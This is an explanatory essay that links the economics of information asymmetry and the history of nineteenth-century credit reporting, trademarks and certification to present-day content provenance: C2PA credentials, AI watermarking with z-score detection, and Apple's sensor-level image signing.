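# How credit reporting, trademarks and certification rebuilt trust in commerce, and what they suggest for the provenance of AI-era content

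## Why strangers need signals, and what happens when the signals fail

Buyers and lenders who deal with people they know can tell who works hard, who pays late and whose goods fall apart. Trade over long distances takes that knowledge away. As more commerce took place between strangers, merchants and lawmakers built institutions to replace that knowledge. Credit reporting firms kept files on borrowers and sold the information to lenders. Trademark law gave each maker a sign that competitors could not lawfully copy. Independent bodies tested goods and certified those that met a standard.

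Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has raised a similar problem for digital media. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that many institutions developed when certain proofs were hard to fake and therefore carried information. A familiar voice was one such proof. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. The fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings.

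The remedies now offered for digital media include signed records of a file's history, hidden watermarks and compulsory labels. Whether credit reporting, trademarks and certification are a good guide to these remedies depends on the problem those older institutions solved, which economists have described fairly exactly.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave the problem its standard form, using the example of used cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. After some months of driving, an owner has a good idea whether the car is sound, but a potential buyer does not. This is an information asymmetry, in which one side of a transaction knows something about quality or honesty that the other cannot observe.

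Suppose that the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 100. An owner values a car of quality q at q dollars, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5q. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owners know q. At any price p up to 100, the owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth p or less to them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is therefore worth

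1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price. At $80 the cars on sale average 40, and buyers will pay only $60 for them. At $60 the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average falls to 30, and buyers will pay only $45. No price above zero stops the slide. (A price above $100 does not help either, since even with every car on offer the average is 50, worth $75 to a buyer.) If buyers could see quality, each sale would create a gain of half the car's quality, or $25 on average. The asymmetry destroys all of it.

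Buyers' ignorance alone would not have stopped the trade. If owners knew no more than buyers, a car of unknown quality would be worth $50 to its owner and $75 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit both. Trade can also revive without buyers knowing the quality of each car. If every car of quality below 50 were kept off the market, all the remaining owners would sell at $100, their cars would average 75, and buyers would value them at $112.50 each. An institution can therefore revive trade just by keeping out the worst goods.

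The slide in the example is a case of adverse selection, in which the worst sellers or applicants are the ones most drawn to an offer, because others cannot tell them from the rest. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance: as an insurer raises its premiums, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need it. He also applied it to village credit in India. Large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50. Despite that gap, a middleman who borrowed in the city and lent in the village was apt to attract the worst risks and lose money, because he did not know the borrowers as the moneylender did. Akerlof quoted a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who would "give credit to anyone who anchors regularly in our bay" but thought twice about people he did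 not know well.

On this account, dishonesty takes money from the people who are cheated and also prevents honest sales, because buyers who expect to be cheated will not pay what honest goods are worth.

### When a signal informs

The owner of a good car wants buyers to know it is good, but saying so does not help, because the owner of a lemon can say the same thing. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) analyzes a similar problem in hiring. An employer cannot observe beforehand how productive an applicant will be, but the applicant can invest in something visible, such as education. That investment separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can make it with less expense or effort. Otherwise everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

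In his numerical example, Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2. A level y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises anyone's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for a Group I worker only if y\* is below 1 and for a Group II worker only if y\* is below 2. With a threshold of 1.5, education costs a Group I worker 1.5 and a Group II worker 0.75, so only Group II workers get it. The educated workers he hires then do produce more, as the employer believed.

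Applied to honesty rather than ability, the condition is that a signal must cost the dishonest more than the honest. The signal need not be expensive. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of education to a tenth for both groups. Everyone now qualifies at the old threshold, so the signal is useless until the employer raises the threshold to somewhere between 10 and 20. But no threshold works if an invention makes the cost the same for everyone or removes it entirely.

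Letters of recommendation failed in much this way. In the early nineteenth century, American wholesalers on the Atlantic coast sold goods on credit to storekeepers a thousand miles inland. *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody* (Weinberg, 2018) recounts that for a time the wholesalers relied on letters supplied by the borrower. The letters were unreliable and open to abuse, as one would expect when a bad risk with an obliging friend could get one about as easily as a good risk could.

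### Three remedies

A lender mostly wants to know how an applicant has behaved before. The Hong Kong shopkeeper learned this by watching which boats came back. From the 1840s, mercantile agencies sold American wholesalers similar information in credit reports, which described a person's or firm's means, character and past conduct.

A shopper choosing between two tins needs to know who made them. A trademark is a sign that shows who made or sold a good, and only its owner may lawfully use it. Akerlof observed that a brand name also lets customers retaliate if the goods disappoint, by no longer buying them. This works only if customers can recognise the maker next time and nobody else sells under the same name.

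For some goods, neither a history nor a name is much help. A patient may be unable to judge a treatment even after having it, so the patient wants to know whether somebody competent has checked the doctor. This calls for certification, a third party's statement that a good, firm or device meets a set standard. Akerlof's examples were the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers.

Each of these remedies restores Spence's condition by giving cheats more to lose. Spence had assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to bother building a reputation for accuracy, and the same is true of most strangers who trade once. A credit file changes that, because a storekeeper who defaults on one wholesaler must then deal with others who have read the file. A trademark puts a maker's future sales at risk with every tin sold. Under certification, the maker of a bad product has to improve it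 or go without the certificate, but only if the certifier is honest, which can't be taken for granted. Akerlof warned that the private institutions that correct this kind of market failure tend to be few and large, and can gather power that does harm in turn.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A well-measured recent case of a failing signal comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers around the world bid for them. Each bid has a price and a short written proposal that serves as a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the platform's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. It splits the sample at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

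They measured the signal by having a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five of these concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task, and counted double. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between when a worker first clicked on the job and when they submitted the bid. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

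Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Good English and a professional tone, which a worker can reuse across applications, had no significant effect on their own. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and once hired they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

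In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that wrote the proposal for the worker. The average score had been 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT; proposals written with the button averaged 11.9 in the last months of the sample. Among these, the proposals that workers spent more time on scored lower. The value of a one-standard-deviation better proposal fell to $14.85, and scores no longer predicted five-star work, though that result rests on only 1,659 hires. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still see differences between proposals, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from them.

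The effect on hiring is harder to establish. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. The cause is similar to the one Akerlof described. Able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they are more likely to lose out when employers can compare little except price. But the simulated market did not collapse as Akerlof's used-car market does. Hiring fell by only 1.5 per cent, and total gains from trade by 1 per cent.

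These are simulated figures for a complete loss of the signal. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that on the same platform, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent in the first five months after the button appeared. They found no change in overall hiring or in wages. This does not contradict the simulation, since workers had used the button for only about 17 per cent of letters and five months is a short time. But employers had already begun to rely more on other signals, and the correlation between a reply and the worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the platform, rose by 22 per cent.

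So employers who could no longer trust the letter turned to a record of past conduct, much as the wholesalers had. That record may not help them much. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in workers' ability, and Cui and colleagues point out that relying on past work favours established workers over newcomers. Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) found that on Upwork, another large marketplace, clients in the job categories most exposed to AI gave less weight to the information in workers' profiles and more to price after ChatGPT's release.

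Some evidence suggests that knowing where a text came from can restore part of its value as a signal. In the study *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Employers on Freelancer.com could not act on such a preference because the platform did not show them which applicants had used the AI writing tool.

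### Origin, integrity and truth

Content provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it has changed, is an attempt to supply that kind of knowledge for digital media. In an opinion piece, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that authentic provenance has become scarce because AI produces competent-looking work so cheaply, and names C2PA as a standard that has begun to meet the need for media files. C2PA refers to both the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and the open technical standard it publishes. The standard provides for a signed record, called a Content Credential, that travels with the file. A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden pattern in the content itself that software can later detect.

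People who ask whether a picture is "real" may be asking about its origin, its integrity or its truth. Origin is who made it, or with what device or software. Integrity is whether anyone has altered it since. Truth is whether what it seems to show actually happened.

Whether a file's origin is known, whether the file has been altered and whether it is truthful are separate questions. A photographer can stage a scene, take the picture with a camera that signs its files, and publish it untouched. The picture still misleads, even though its origin is known and the file is intact. A newspaper can crop and brighten an honest photograph without making it false. A bystander's video of a real event may reach the public with no record of its origin. In the Hong Kong fraud the decisive question was origin, and an employee with a reliable way to check who was on the call could have refused the transfers.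 A signed photograph with a false caption is a harder case, because the signature can be valid.

The closest commercial equivalent of a provenance record is a trademark combined with an unbroken seal. The buyer of a sealed tin with a known name on it can tell who packed it and that nobody has opened it since, but the food may still be bad. To judge the food beforehand, the buyer needs either the packer's past record or the word of someone who has tested the contents. Similarly, a viewer who has established who signed a photograph still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

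## How content provenance works

A viewer needs to know who signed a piece of content and what the signer vouched for before deciding whether to believe the signer. A Content Credential is meant to supply this information. A watermark can show that a picture or text came from a particular AI system, even when no record comes with it. In September 2026 Apple introduced another method, in which the camera sensor signs a picture before it reaches the phone's software. A positive result from any of these methods proves only a specific fact, which is usually less than a viewer would like to know.

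### A signed record for one photograph

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a warehouse fire with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a Content Credential into the photo's JPEG file. In its specification, C2PA calls this record a manifest and divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are statements about the file. The camera might record its make and lens, the time, the location and a thumbnail of the picture. It must also include a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second picture with the same string. The hash, which C2PA calls a hard binding, therefore ties the record to this picture alone.

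The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that never needs to leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature, but can't use the public key to sign anything.

Suppose a forger wants to add more smoke to the picture. Changing the pixels changes the picture's hash, which no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger corrects the assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature is no longer valid, and only the camera's private key can make a new one. The forger can still delete the whole record, or write a new record and sign it with another key.

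To detect a signature made with some other key, the viewer's software has to identify the key's holder. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which an issuer states who holds the key. A higher issuer may vouch for that issuer, and the chain ends at an issuer on the software's trust list. Web browsers and PDF readers have relied on similar lists for years (C2PA, 2025). C2PA now runs its own trust list as part of a conformance programme.

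C2PA separates the assertions that the signing device or software makes itself from those it gathers, such as a caption somebody typed in, and the signer vouches only for the first kind. Whether the signer vouches for a location depends on where it is recorded. If the coordinates appear only in the file's ordinary metadata, the hash protects them from later changes, but the signer isn't responsible for their accuracy. If the camera copies them into an assertion of its own, the signer is stating where the picture was taken.

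### What a checking tool can establish

Under the specification, a manifest that passes the checks has one of three statuses. Each status in the table includes the one above it.

| Status | What the tool has established | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Formed | The record follows the rules of the format | Anyone could have written or altered it |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the record since signing, the certificate was in date, and the tool has not found it revoked | The signer could be a stranger using a borrowed name |
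| Trusted | The certificate leads back to an issuer on the tool's list | The signer's statements could be false |

The step from Valid to Trusted matters most for identity, because anyone can make their own certificate that names a famous news agency as the holder. A manifest signed with that certificate can be Valid if nobody has altered it since, but no issuer on the list vouches for the name. A tool may also let users keep a private "address book" of signers they trust directly, such as a freelancer they know.

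Separately, the tool recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two match, nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since it was signed.

If the photograph of the fire passes all these checks, the viewer knows that the record was signed with a key certified by a listed issuer, and that the picture is the one that was signed. The signer here is the camera, or strictly its maker's credential, not the photographer. The core standard leaves out people's identities, although an extension lets them add their names. The viewer still does not know whether the fire was real. C2PA accepts in its explainer that a file's history does not settle whether what it shows is true.

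Because certificates expire, the tool also needs evidence of when the record was signed. An independent time-stamping service can certify that the signature existed by a given moment. The tool can then accept the record many years later, provided the certificate was valid at that moment.

An issuer that learns of a stolen key can revoke the certificate. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that signing software ask the issuer just before signing whether the certificate is still valid, and store the answer with the signature. If a tool checking the manifest can't reach the issuer's service, it records the failure but does not reject the manifest because of it. Fakes that a thief signs before anyone notices the theft may also pass, because the tool checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

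### The same photograph, edited and published

The photojournalist next crops and brightens the picture in editing software that supports the standard. When the software opens the file, it checks the camera's manifest and stores the result. After the edits, it writes and signs a second manifest, which contains a list of the changes, a hash of the new picture and a copy of the camera's manifest. When the newspaper makes a smaller copy for its website, its publishing system can add a third manifest. A reader would find the newspaper's signature on the latest manifest and could trace the picture back to the camera.

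The reader's tool can fully check only the last of these manifests, because the camera's hash belongs to the uncropped picture, which the reader usually doesn't have. C2PA acknowledges this in the explainer, and it is why the editing software records the result of its own check. The reader therefore has to rely on the software's check of the camera's record. Software that had been tampered with could sign a false statement that the record matched, and nothing in the published file would show that it was false.

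The history can also have gaps. If the photojournalist crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded and the camera's hash no longer matches the picture. If the newspaper then opens the file in a program that does support the standard and signs the result, it implicitly vouches for the crop. The reader has to rely on the newspaper's reputation for that step, much as the buyer of a sealed tin relies on the packer for what happened before it was sealed.

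Some gaps are deliberate, as when a photographer who fears reprisals wants the location removed before publication. Because the camera signed a list of hashes and not the location itself, the newspaper's software can delete the location and leave the camera's signature intact. The software must note in its own claim which assertion it removed, and it may not remove the list of edits or the picture's hash. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that individual products could override such protections. They also note that some creators want their names always attached to their work, while others do not want to be identified at all.

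### When someone strips the record

An altered picture fails the hash check and the viewer gets a warning, but a picture without a manifest produces no warning. Suppose a website re-encodes the photograph of the fire and discards the metadata. The picture looks the same to readers, but a checking tool finds no assertions, signature or hash. The tool can't distinguish this file from one that never had a record, and without the hash it can't detect whether someone has added smoke.

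C2PA announced that version 2.3 of its standard extended manifests to live video and plain text files. In plain text, the manifest consists of invisible characters, so a retyped copy won't include it.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and let people find it from the content alone. One way is to use a fingerprint, which software computes from what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays roughly the same when someone shrinks or compresses the picture, so a tool can fingerprint the stripped copy and search the repository for a near match. Another way is to use a watermark that holds a reference to the stored manifest. C2PA calls both fingerprints and watermarks soft bindings, and calls a credential that people can recover this way durable.

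A recovered record is weaker evidence than an attached one. Its hash belongs to the file that the newspaper signed, and the re-encoded copy has different bytes, so the comparison fails even if nobody meant any harm. The viewer has found the history of a picture that closely resembles this one. If a forger added smoke to the picture before stripping the record from the file, the search could still return the genuine record, and the viewer would have to compare the copy by eye with the thumbnail in the manifest. For this reason, C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash.

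### How software hides and reads a watermark

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a signature should break if anyone alters the document, while a watermark on AI-generated content should survive quite significant alterations. Older watermarks had to be hard to forge because they marked a thing as genuine, but a watermark that marks a thing as AI-generated has to be hard to remove.

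A common way to watermark pictures uses two neural networks that developers train together. One hides a message by making tiny changes to the colours across the whole picture, and the other learns to read it. During training, the developers compress, crop and blur the marked pictures before the second network reads them, so it learns to read damaged copies. The mark can then survive being saved as a smaller JPEG or moderately cropped, because enough of the pattern remains. It is less likely to survive if someone has another AI model redraw the picture, since that can keep the scene while replacing the fine detail that carried the mark.

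Text has no such fine detail, because a reader sees every word. Replacing words with synonyms after the text is finished can change its meaning, so most recent methods act while the model is writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one such scheme in 2023. For each new word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into random-looking "green" and "red" lists, then makes the green words slightly more likely to come next. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can work out which list each word was on and count the green ones.

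Someone who writes without the key should hit green words only by chance. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T words should contain about γT green ones. The detector compares this with the number it actually finds, G, and divides the difference by the spread that chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In a 200-word passage with γ = 0.5, chance alone would produce about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. An unwatermarked passage would score that high about once in 90,000 tests, so a platform that used this score as its cutoff and tested a million human-written passages of this length would wrongly flag about 11.

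The same formula shows how editing weakens detection. Suppose someone rewrites half of the passage's 200 words, so that those words fall on the green list only by chance. The other 100 words are still 65 per cent green, so the expected count is 65 + 50 = 115 and z falls to 2.1. About one human-written passage in 60 would score at least that high. A 50-word extract from the untouched text would also have a z of 2.1, because 65 per cent of 50 words is 32.5. In an 800-word text, rewriting half of the words in the same way would still leave a z of 4.2.

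Predictable text is hard to watermark even before anyone edits it. A watermark can only influence the choice of a word where the model has several plausible options, and in computer code the next word is often nearly forced. If the share of green words rises only to 55 per cent, 200 words give a z-score of 1.4, which is very weak evidence of a watermark. Pictures, sound and video allow far more variation, and Susser and colleagues describe them as relatively easy to watermark for that reason.

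A high z is strong evidence that the text, or much of it, came from a system that uses this key. It does not identify the person who requested the text or show that anything in it is false. A low z may mean that a person wrote the text, that someone edited it heavily, that it was too short to test reliably, or that it came from a model without the watermark.

### The state of watermarking in 2026

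The quality of watermarked text has improved a good deal. Kirchenbauer's scheme shifts the odds of particular words, but Susser and colleagues report that newer methods can make watermarked text provably indistinguishable from ordinary output to anyone without the key. Watermark detectors can also come with a guarantee about false alarms, which is difficult for a detector that relies on writing style alone.

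Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that an attacker can eventually remove any watermark of this type without knowing the key, provided the attacker can make small random changes and tell whether the quality has held up. Watermarking also depends on the companies that run the models, and anyone can avoid it by running a model that doesn't add a watermark. Google does put its SynthID watermark on the output of its commercial AI products, and 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was among the companies that had adopted Google's technology for generated images.

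Susser and colleagues conclude that people should use watermarks less to judge single items and more to measure how much AI content is circulating, as epidemiologists test wastewater to follow a disease. The 200-word passage with half its words rewritten shows why this might work. A detector that flags every score above 2.1 would catch about half of such passages and wrongly flag about 1.7 per cent of human ones. Out of 100,000 articles, of which 20,000 came from a watermarked model, it would flag about 10,000 AI articles and 1,360 human ones. A platform that knew both rates could calculate the true figure of 20,000 from the total flagged. But people would have written roughly one in eight of the flagged articles, so the platform could not fairly punish anyone on this evidence. In practice, it also would not know the detection rate very well, because that depends on how heavily people edit.

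### Signing at the camera sensor

Apple Reference Image is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Its design starts from Apple's (2026) criticism that earlier systems such as C2PA sign a picture only after the phone has heavily processed it. By then, an attacker could have fed false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or taken over the operating system and changed the picture, and the phone would sign the fake. Signing the raw sensor readings immediately would close that gap, but raw readings aren't a viewable picture.

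In Apple's Reference Image mode, the camera sensor restarts in a restricted state, reads the light and immediately signs the readings, which the sensor's own software can't modify. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it. The phone's security chip adds a signature for the few details that the sensor can't access, such as the zoom setting. The signed data stays on the phone as a "digital negative".

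If the photographer wants a picture that others can check, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data. The servers confirm that the signatures are genuine and that the sensor belongs to that phone. They then do the minimum processing needed to make the readings viewable, and Apple's signing service signs the result. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can inspect the software that does this. The photographer gets a normal photo to edit freely and a reference image that keeps whatever the edits remove.

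Apple's system also sets an earliest and a latest time for each photograph. The phone collects a time-stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the most recent one. The sensor signs that stamp along with its readings, so the picture can't be older than the stamp. A stamp collected after the shot shows that the picture already existed by then. If the phone collected stamps at 14:00 and 14:10 and the photographer pressed the shutter at 14:09, the picture must date from between 14:00 and 14:10. The system also works offline, but the window widens, and a photographer who had no connection for two days could prove the date only to within two days.

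All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. This matters to someone who photographs police violence and also posts holiday pictures. Apple can still revoke a single photo or all photos from one sensor. It decides when to do so by using a private AI model that scores whether the raw readings look like the output of its sensors, and by keeping a running score for each sensor. The yes or no that viewers see therefore rests on a probability. Gregory, who helped to model the harms that C2PA could cause and whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help attackers.

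A valid reference image proves that a genuine sensor in one of these phones recorded this light within the stated period, and that Apple has not revoked the picture. It doesn't show who took the picture or where, so it doesn't protect against a false caption.

### The argument over Apple's design

Apple makes three further complaints about existing systems, which C2PA's documents only partly address. One is that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can corrupt the record without the viewer knowing. The viewer has to trust what the editing software reports, and C2PA concedes that a viewer can't check earlier versions directly. Apple avoids this problem by certifying only the unedited picture, while C2PA's approach also covers the cropped and brightened version that a newspaper prints, as well as video, documents and the use of AI tools.

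The second complaint is that earlier systems have taken the time from the device's own operating system. The C2PA specification allows such a time as an untrusted extra, but it also provides for independent time-stamping services with their own trust list. A stamp from one of these services corresponds to Apple's later bound. It shows that the signature existed by a certain time, but not that the picture was new.

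The third concerns privacy. Apple warns that C2PA records can tie a picture to a particular device or person. C2PA does not require a name and permits the removal of sensitive details, but Kaye and Dixon's findings suggest that Apple's warning may hold for products in practice. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises discussions in which developers objected that the anonymity Apple itself promises photographers depends on Apple's cloud.

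The developers also raised a simpler objection: someone can photograph a screen. A person could generate a picture of a burning warehouse, show it on a good monitor and take a reference image of the monitor. The signature would be genuine, because the sensor did record that light, and no key would have leaked. Apple wants the authenticated image to correspond to the scene in front of the camera, but here that scene is a monitor. This would matter even more if a bank accepted a reference image as proof of a customer's face, and developers questioned whether identity checks were a suitable use.

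Gregory notes that Apple's technical description does not specify whether the fraud analysis looks for pictures of screens, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Such a check would presumably also estimate a probability, and forgers could test better screens and lenses against it. I expect it would still stop casual attempts. Gregory regards Apple's method as the most reliable yet for tying a photo to what the sensor received, and the possibility of photographing a screen does not undermine that claim.

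### When a credential and a watermark disagree

Susser and colleagues cite Nemecek and colleagues (2026), who argue that using credentials and watermarks together may produce contradictions. For example, someone could generate a picture of a fire with a tool that adds a watermark, strip any credential, and then crop the picture in editing software that supports C2PA. The software would sign a new manifest that lists a crop to a file of unknown origin. The manifest would be Trusted and the hash would match, but a detector would find an AI system's watermark.

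Both results are correct. The credential shows what signed the file after the crop, but does not record that a camera took the picture. A viewer who reads a tick beside the picture as "real photograph" is mistaken, and in this case should rely on the watermark.

The reverse can happen to an honest photographer who removes a rubbish bin from the foreground with an AI tool that watermarks everything it exports. The detector reports AI content, while the credential lists a camera capture followed by one AI edit. The credential gives the better account because C2PA has a field that marks which steps an AI system performed. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine photograph by running a copy through such a tool and circulating the result. The photographer's best defence would be to produce the signed original.

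The harder conflict is when a detector finds an AI watermark in an unedited picture whose trusted camera signature and hash both check out. The detector may have raised a false alarm, somebody may have copied a watermark onto the scene, or a thief may have the camera's key. The camera may also have photographed a screen showing an AI-generated image. If the watermark survived being displayed and photographed, the signature and the detector are both correct, since a camera took the picture and AI made what it shows.

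## Credit reporting: a shared record of past conduct

A valid signature shows which key signed a file, but not whether the signer has told the truth before. American wholesalers had much the same problem when they sold on credit to distant storekeepers. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York textile merchant and abolitionist who had failed in the financial panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency to find out for wholesalers which storekeepers could be relied on to pay.

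### How the Mercantile Agency worked

Tappan needed someone in every town who knew the local storekeepers. He mostly recruited lawyers, who sent him reports without pay. In return, the agency asked its customers to hire these correspondents to collect debts in distant towns (Brennecke 2016, *Information Acquisition in Antebellum U.S. Credit Markets*). Abraham Lincoln was one of the correspondents. By Weinberg's figures, the agency had just over 300 of them in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s.

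The agency wanted two updates a year on each business, covering what became known as the three Cs. Character meant honesty, diligence and sober habits. Capacity meant ability in business, judged from past employment and ventures. Capital meant the property a man owned or could get from his family. Correspondents judged character largely from local talk and their own opinions. In 1844 one described a merchant as honest but thought he needed watching because singing took up too much of his time.

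Clerks in New York copied the reports into ledgers, which numbered more than 100 by 1851. Subscribers paid an annual fee, typically around $100, that rose with their sales. Lenders bore the cost, whereas today the borrower usually pays for a bond rating. To learn about a storekeeper, a subscriber or a trusted clerk went to the office and handed in a ticket with the storekeeper's name. An employee set the ledger on a raised desk, tilted so that the visitor could not see the page, and read the entry aloud while the visitor took notes. This made it harder for non-subscribers to get the information. It also kept the agency from handing out damaging statements in writing, which mattered once storekeepers began to sue.

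To win over doubtful merchants, Tappan invited them to bring a list of their bad debts and see, free of charge, what his books had contained about those debtors when the goods were sold, according to *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt published by Bunk. He had 133 subscribers by August 1841. Brennecke gives 280 for 1844 and 1,181 for 1855.

### From stories to ratings

In 1857 a rival, the Bradstreet Company, began selling a bound book that replaced the reports with codes. An A meant a business was good for any amount, and an E meant it was fair for small sums. Numbers stood for remarks, such as 12 for a man who did not attend closely to business. Subscribers could now look up a storekeeper without leaving their desks, and hundreds switched from the Mercantile Agency to Bradstreet.

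The Mercantile Agency objected that nobody could tell from a code alone whether it was based on solid information, but it published its own book, with a lock and key, in 1859. From 1864 it rated each business separately on "pecuniary strength" and "general credit", since wealth and reliability did not always go together. The book grew from 120,000 entries that year to 1,180,000 in 1890.

The agency's objection was fair, and it applied to its own book as well. Clerks had no fixed rule for turning a page of facts, opinions and rumours into a code, and headquarters repeatedly scolded the branches for ratings that did not match the ledgers. The code also did not show whether the information was recent or its source reliable. The agency warned in its prefaces that subscribers who relied on the book alone doubled their risk.

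### Lenders who looked after bad news

Whenever a subscriber asked about a firm, a clerk wrote the subscriber's number in the ledger under the latest report. Brennecke used these numbers to work out who had asked about whom, and roughly when. She collected all 37,435 reports on 4,584 New Orleans firms from 1850 to 1860. The annual fee then covered unlimited reports, but subscribers heard only 35 per cent of those she collected.

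One of the firms belonged to P. Adolphe Lanauze, a hardware merchant whom the first correspondent thought "good and safe". Correspondents wrote 18 reports on him in that decade, including nine that nobody asked to hear. In July 1857 a correspondent mentioned that Lanauze had lent money to his brother after a business failure. Three subscribers asked about him before the next report arrived in January.

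Across the sample, a subscriber was 48 per cent more likely to start consulting a firm's reports after that firm had defaulted, and 51 per cent more likely after another of the subscriber's borrowers had defaulted, especially one in the same trade or ethnic group. A bad turn in the New Orleans cotton market raised the likelihood by 15 per cent, while good economic news had no detectable effect. In 1857, despite the panic, New Yorkers asked about New Orleans firms no more than usual and perhaps less. Brennecke suggests that they were busy with northern borrowers, who failed more often, or that they lost interest in the reports once New York's banks stopped buying merchants' promissory notes.

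Many lenders evidently gave credit after a first meeting or on a colleague's word, and checked the file when something seemed wrong. The file could still give storekeepers a reason to behave well, since they could not know which wholesaler would check it. But a lender who waited until a default to check the file had already shipped the goods. A viewer who looks up a photograph's history only after somebody calls it a fake is in a similar position.

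### How good the reports were

Some customers were delighted, including one who claimed in 1851 that he saved a hundred dollars for every dollar he spent on information. But some entries proved misleading. In 1855 a correspondent described Robert L. Brown, a Virginia planter, as a poor manager and slow to pay, but "very good for debts". Brown went bankrupt soon afterwards, owing $50,000.

Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen tested the printed ratings more systematically in a working paper, *Calculability and Trust*, which Weinberg summarises. They took the 1877 ratings of 247 Chicago dry-goods retailers and checked which firms failed over the next seven years. Neither pecuniary strength nor general credit was significantly related to failure, but only 16 firms failed, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

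The same ledgers did contain two useful warnings. Firms were significantly more likely to fail if a correspondent had noted that they were slow to pay or had refused to give the agency a financial statement. Both notes recorded something the firm had done. The ratings combined such facts with guesses about wealth and opinions about character, and seem to have been less useful than the best of those facts alone. Wholesalers could have supplied far more facts of this kind, because they knew which customers paid late, but they would not share their payment records with the agency or with one another.

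Critics complained mostly about gossip and spite. An 1853 book of business advice warned that a merchant's credit depended on unknown agents who might be careless, malicious or open to bribes. Thomas Meagher's long attack on the agencies, published in 1876, compared their ratings of the same firms and found large discrepancies. One agency dismissed him as a dishonest former employee. That may be true, but anyone who subscribed to two agencies could check his comparison.

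The way the agencies paid their correspondents made their grudges more dangerous. *The Untold History of Transparency* (Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, 2014) describes William Parmerlee, a lawyer in Sedalia, Missouri, who reported for Bradstreet. When the merchant house Minter Brothers gave its legal work to someone else in 1890, Parmerlee vowed to ruin the firm within 90 days and looked forward to the debt collection work that would follow. He began sending in bad reports, and the firm's creditors called in their loans. Minter Brothers won a libel verdict against Bradstreet thirteen years later.

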